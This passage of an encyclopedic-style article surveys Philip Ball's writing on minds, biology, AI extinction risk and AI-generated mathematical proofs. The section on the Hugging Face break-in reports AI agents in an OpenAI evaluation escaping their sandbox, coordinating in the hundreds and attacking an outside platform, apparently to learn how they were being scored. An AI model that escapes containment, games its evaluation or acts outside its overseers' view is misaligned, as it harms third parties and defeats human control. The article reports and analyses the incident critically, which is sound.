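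He made a similar claim about common sense, which he thought would not appear with more processing power and would have to be put in "by hand". That was a forecast about behaviour, and it has aged badly, because later language models became much better at everyday reasoning, mainly through larger networks and more training, without anyone writing in the rules. Their progress doesn't affect his claim about experience, since better answers do not settle whether a system feels anything.

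Ball also questioned the goal of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything a human can. Since he saw the human mind as one of many possible kinds, he saw no particular reason to aim AI at it, and he wondered whether the goal was "a pointless fantasy". Employers pay for human abilities, which is a commercial reason to pursue it, but Ball's point was that a machine can do a person's job without having a person's kind of mind.

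Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, gives an odd answer to Ball's question about the brain in a dish. It ties consciousness to how far a system's parts act back on one another. Signals in today's chips mostly run one way, so on this theory a digital computer could act as if it were conscious without being so. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Book of Minds Quotes*, Ball reports that Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch thinks some existing brain organoids may already be slightly conscious. If Koch is right, a pea-sized piece of tissue like the one from Ball's arm could be further along the experience axis than any computer. The theory is far from settled, and Ball presents it in the book as one account among several.

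### What reviewers objected to

The Science review of *The Book of Minds* (2022), *An exploration of real, virtual, and possible minds* (Gomez-Marin, 2022), was friendly but critical in places. In the passage on the University of Chicago Press page for the book, Gomez-Marin called it "wide and balanced" and a swift read, but warned that Ball risked "biting off more than we can chew" and compared parts of it to the rambling of an educated, passionate dilettante. He also thought Ball's balance would please mainstream academics and partly obscure the bolder minority views. Prospect's review, *Peering into other minds* (2022), was warmer, though Ball writes for the magazine. The reviewer approved of Ball's dismissal of mind uploading as a category error.

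Clegg (2022), reviewing *The Book of Minds*, liked the idea of a map but thought that deciding where to put anything on it involved "a lot of guesswork". He noted that some versions include dead people and God. Those positions come from surveys in which psychologists asked people how much experience and agency they thought various beings had. The resulting numbers measure opinions about minds, and nobody, including Ball, has an instrument for measuring experience itself.

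Two philosophers criticized the definition. One of them, Jane O'Grady, thought it excluded machines from the start and made having a mind something that can be known only from the inside (*The problem of consciousness*, The Spectator, 2022). She added that Nagel had been reminding philosophers that experience is subjective, not defining mind. Her objection about machines goes too far, because the definition leaves open whether there is something it is like to be a machine. Her objection about knowledge is harder to answer, because if nobody can check for experience from outside, Ball could not know that every computer was mindless.

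Francescotti (2023) made this objection in *All manner of mind*. Ball describes real differences between brains and computers, but these do not imply that computers lack minds, and denying outright that they have them is hard to reconcile with his advice to be open about unfamiliar minds. Francescotti also noted that memory, intelligence and planning can occur without conscious feeling, so it is odd to make feeling a requirement for having a mind. The chess program, for example, has a position on several of Ball's axes, yet his definition would remove it from the map. Studying machines as if they were minds, as Ball suggests, would keep it there, but only by setting the definition aside.

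In *Philip Ball: The Book of Minds review*, for The Arts Desk, Jon Turney objected that the map might not explain anything. He found it a good way to organise a huge amount of material, but thought the evidence was sketchy or nonexistent by the chapters on future AI and aliens. He noted that humans are still trying to describe their own minds, the only kind they know well, and that adding other possible minds might make this harder.

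Ball had conceded much of this in advance by calling "mind" an "irreducibly fuzzy" word and leaving the map's coordinates open. His best defence is the more modest claim that the map corrects bad habits. In the synopsis of a June 2026 talk, *The Space of Possible Minds* (Ball, 2026), he argued that people who keep the human mind as their standard risk two mistakes: seeing a person in the machine, and reducing human thought to an algorithm. O'Grady had warned about the second mistake in her review. A map can help with both even if nobody measures its axes, but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular machine feels something.

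## Writing about AI since 2023

### Genes, cells and goals

In *How Life Works* (2023), Ball returned from writing about minds to writing about bodies and argued against treating the genome as a blueprint. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a finger the way a line on a blueprint corresponds to a wall. Genes mostly specify proteins or help to control other genes, and what a protein does depends on the cell it is in, the neighbouring cells and the stage of growth. Identical twins have almost the same DNA but different fingerprints, because small differences in how the skin grows in the womb affect the ridges.

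Regrown limbs illustrate what the blueprint leaves out. When Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler what tells an octopus how to regrow an arm, Ball answered with salamanders and axolotls, which can replace whole limbs. The cells involved share one genome, so the genome alone cannot determine which become wrist and which become elbow. Ball said the cells have to find out where they are by communicating. They exchange chemicals, tug on one another's membranes and pass electrical signals. He said biologists know these means of communication but cannot yet follow what the cells are communicating.

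Ball agreed with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that a gene variant will spread if it helps an organism leave more offspring, and that following such variants is a good way to study evolution. He objected to using the same picture to explain life as a whole, because "there is no life in that picture". It presents genes as little agents competing to replicate, when cells do the replicating.

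He attributed agency to cells and organisms instead. On his account, it is a real product of evolution that biologists can study without assuming a designer or a conscious mind. A bacterium that swims towards food has a little agency, since it changes course as conditions change. A sceptic could reply that a thermostat also corrects itself towards a target, and that evolution set the bacterium's target much as an engineer set the thermostat's. Ball's best answer is that agency depends on having something to lose, however simple the behaviour, and that the bacterium's goal serves its own survival while the thermostat has nothing at stake.

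Cowen also asked whether cells compute. Ball accepted this as one way to describe a regrowing limb but was more doubtful about brains. He could see why people compare neurons, which trigger one another with electrical pulses, to transistors on a chip. But he called himself "fairly agnostic" and felt that computation was not necessarily the most useful way to think about cognition. Cowen suggested that an atheist has to believe the brain computes, at least in Alan Turing's sense. Ball replied that some physicists describe every interaction between particles as computation. The brain computes in that sense, he said, but so does everything else, so the idea may not help neuroscientists build a theory.

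Ball's doubt concerns a loose sense of "computation". In Turing's stricter sense, a process is computable if some step-by-step procedure could reproduce it. If the physics of the brain is computable, a powerful enough machine could in principle imitate what a brain does, even if comparing brains to computers does little to help neuroscientists. Ball is questioning how best to explain brains, and his doubt sets no limit on what AI can do.

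### A convenient myth and some designer viruses

In December 2023 Nature published Ball's feature on AI and reproducibility, the ability of other scientists to get the same result. AI can make results harder to reproduce. For example, a model may seem to diagnose a disease from medical images when it has only picked up an accidental difference between two hospitals, and then fail on patients elsewhere.

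In the same May 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked which recent stories might last as myths. Ball suggested zombies, and then AI. He said people were anxious about the technology and would need stories to think with, as he had argued in *The Modern Myths*. But he called the story already in circulation, in which a superintelligent AI doesn't need people and wipes them out, "a very convenient myth for AI companies", because it placed the danger in an indefinite future and let companies say they were taking care of it. He wanted people to worry about deepfakes, misinformation, and misuse by people who think AI is more powerful than it is.

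By 2026 Ball was writing about AI in columns for The New World. His subjects ranged from asking a machine for the answer to life, the universe and everything to using AI to design viruses. News of the virus work broke in early August, when Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) linked the work to a "nightmare scenario" of pathogens created too quickly for existing surveillance to catch.

In *AI is designing viruses*, Ball was calmer about the research itself. A team at Stanford University had used AI models to design bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. The researchers made about 300 of the designs, and a combination of sixteen of the resulting viruses killed antibiotic-resistant strains of *E. coli*. Doctors have occasionally cured otherwise untreatable infections with bacteriophages, but the treatments often contain an unknown mix. If the viruses were designed from scratch,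 doctors would know exactly what they were giving. The team had also excluded sequences from viruses known to infect people or plants.

Ball was measured about the weapons risk, because a malicious group would find it far easier to adapt a known pathogen than to invent one. He still wanted much stricter controls introduced soon on access to the genetic data of dangerous viruses, because the field relied partly on voluntary guidelines. So he does not dismiss every warning about an AI catastrophe. He probably took this one seriously because he could see how the technology would lead to harm and name a rule that would stop that from happening.

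### Ten per cent

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training advanced models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he posted that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, backed him and put the chance of extinction above 10%.

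Ball replied within about a week in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). In 2024 he had stressed how well the extinction story suited AI companies, but he now wrote that he did not think such claims were purely cynical marketing, and that Coxon and Hubinger seemed to be acting in good faith. He was disturbed instead by how badly equipped the media were to question them.

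Ball first questioned Hubinger's 10% estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached it, and to Ball it looked "plucked out of thin air". The period it covers is also unclear. Ball took it to mean the next ten years, while Gilman took it to mean the current decade, which had less than five years left. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count, so any figure has to be a judgement, but a forecaster can still list the steps that would lead to it and say how likely each one is. Ball was right to ask for that. But the lack of a stated method does not make 10% too high, and anyone who thinks the risk is negligible also needs an argument.

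Ball also denied that working in the industry makes someone a good forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has warned of extinction too, but Ball noted that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness. Ball was just as critical of optimists such as Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate and a founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which Ball wrote leaves people who actually develop drugs staring into the distance.

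These examples show that a Nobel prize does not settle a question outside the winner's field, but they don't show that insiders are worse judges of AI than outsiders. Gilman reports the obvious reply from Samuel Marks, who works on supervising advanced models at Anthropic. Marks said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed, and that competition keeps them building it anyway. Staff see models before the public does, and Coxon gave up his job. But people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to apply for work at an AI company, so the alarm among staff may partly reflect who gets hired.

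Ball also complained that some language about AI shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. Reporters write that a model has "gone rogue", and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, had discussed AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon like a virus. Ball argued that fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes needed urgent legislation. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London, who thinks talk of existential risk (the possibility that AI causes extinction or an equally irreversible disaster) may act as a smokescreen for these harms, whether or not anyone intends it.

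The smokescreen argument needs evidence that a law on deepfakes or fraud, for example, stalled because legislators were focused on extinction risk, since a parliament can otherwise deal with both. Ball's own column on viruses asked for rules against a danger that was still mostly in the future.

In October he broadened his criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect. He argued that the real dispute was about framing rather than probabilities. In his account, the industry had set the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, warning that AI is too powerful to control also flatters the people who make it. Ball described Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the stunned presenter replying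 only "Wow".

The essay's standfirst describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself", but Ball's own history of the story does not quite support this. He traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of them was selling AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building superintelligence. The industry may have amplified the story and profited from it, but it did not invent it, and who gains from the story does not determine whether it is true.

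### The break-in at Hugging Face

Ball applied his argument to a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a programming environment. The agents got out of what should have been a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to this incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had.

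Ball followed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in blaming OpenAI. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. Ball added that the operators could have switched the system off at any time, "had they been paying attention".

The evaluator METR published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This is apparently the report Ball criticised for its office vocabulary of "coordinators" and "recruiters". METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

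None of this clears OpenAI of blame, but it makes the off switch less reassuring. A switch helps only if somebody notices a reason to use it, and here hundreds of agents were working together in an unplanned way while the people in charge weren't watching. The best reply from Coxon's side is that Ball and Mitchell have described how a serious loss of control would probably begin, with a careless team, a badly configured test and a system able to exploit the gap. Engineers will make mistakes like these again, with more capable models. The missing safeguards limit what the incident implies about products on sale, but developers have to test dangerous abilities and often need to switch safeguards off to do it.

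That is still a long way from extinction. The agents were looking for a scoring method, not trying to kill anyone, and Coxon should have explained the steps in between to his audience. Ball's point about responsibility also holds up. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court can rule on that allegation without deciding whether the agents went rogue.

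### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In late October 2026 mathematicians packed a room at the Royal Society in London to discuss what AI had left for them to do. OpenAI had just released more than 700 AI-generated papers. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result that James Maynard of Oxford called the most important in analytic number theory for a century.

In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, Ball (2026) reported that finding proofs was no longer the bottleneck in mathematics, and that mathematicians now had to value "sense-making" over producing them. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because its statements follow from rules as strict as those of chess. OpenAI made no real attempt to explain the results in its papers, which one speaker compared to a genius's undigested notebooks. When someone accused the AI companies of bad faith, the audience applauded.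 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge asked what mathematicians should do if AI no longer needs them. Ball thought that explaining machine proofs would be the human skill most in demand "for now", but left open whether that would change. He also mentioned that the full Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved, though it was solved nine days after the column's date.

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which only 1 and the number itself divide exactly. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given point. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in that estimate to the zeta function. For values of s greater than 1, this is the sum

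ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have an ordinary "real" part and an "imaginary" part that is a multiple of the square root of −1. The function equals zero for certain values of s. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to explain. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½.

If that is true, the number of primes is always close to the estimate. Below one million, the formula gives about 78,630 primes and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis limits the error at that point to about 550, and it gives a similar limit for numbers far too large to check. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1, which allows much larger errors.

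On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed logical rules. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says it also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had verified the proof by the next day, according to Quanta Books' *Essential Reading in the Age of Math 2.0* (2026). Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis.

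Ball's essay *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* appeared in Marginalia on 30 November 2026. He wrote that a proof Lean has passed is generally considered "probably correct", and quoted the mathematical physicist Jon Keating of Oxford, who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis very credible. Ball could have been firmer by then, because Lean had checked every step and people had only to confirm that the statement it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis.

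Ball called the result a milestone not just for mathematics, and in some ways bigger than Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's last theorem. He found the mathematicians' shock understandable, even where it turned into hyperbole. But he did not accept that machines are about to solve every scientific problem. Producing proofs is only part of mathematics, and according to the introduction, interpreting and explaining them "is a human endeavor". Ball also complained that a "hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism" had taken the place of wisdom and serious reflection in the development of AI.

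Several mathematicians support him. Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said of the new result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had argued that summer for less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof of a result to replace the first one. A group of mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 did not mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. The Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages as a document, and nobody has read it through. When Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge, the lecture theatre was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

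Others doubt that people have kept much of an advantage. Yates, a mathematician, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compared it to Move 37, which commentators on a 2016 game of Go took for a mistake until the program AlphaGo won with it. Gowers's question in October went further, because an AI that no longer needs mathematicians would not need them as interpreters either.

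The disagreement arises because the phrase "a human endeavor" covers both understanding a proof and explaining it. If the aim is for people to understand why the theorem is true, they have to do that themselves, but someone or something else could explain it to them. Language models already explain mathematics to students every day. Ball's "for now" in The New World allowed for this, but the line in Marginalia does not. If a model writes the first version of the Riemann proof that a mathematician can follow from start to finish, explaining proofs will no longer be only human work.
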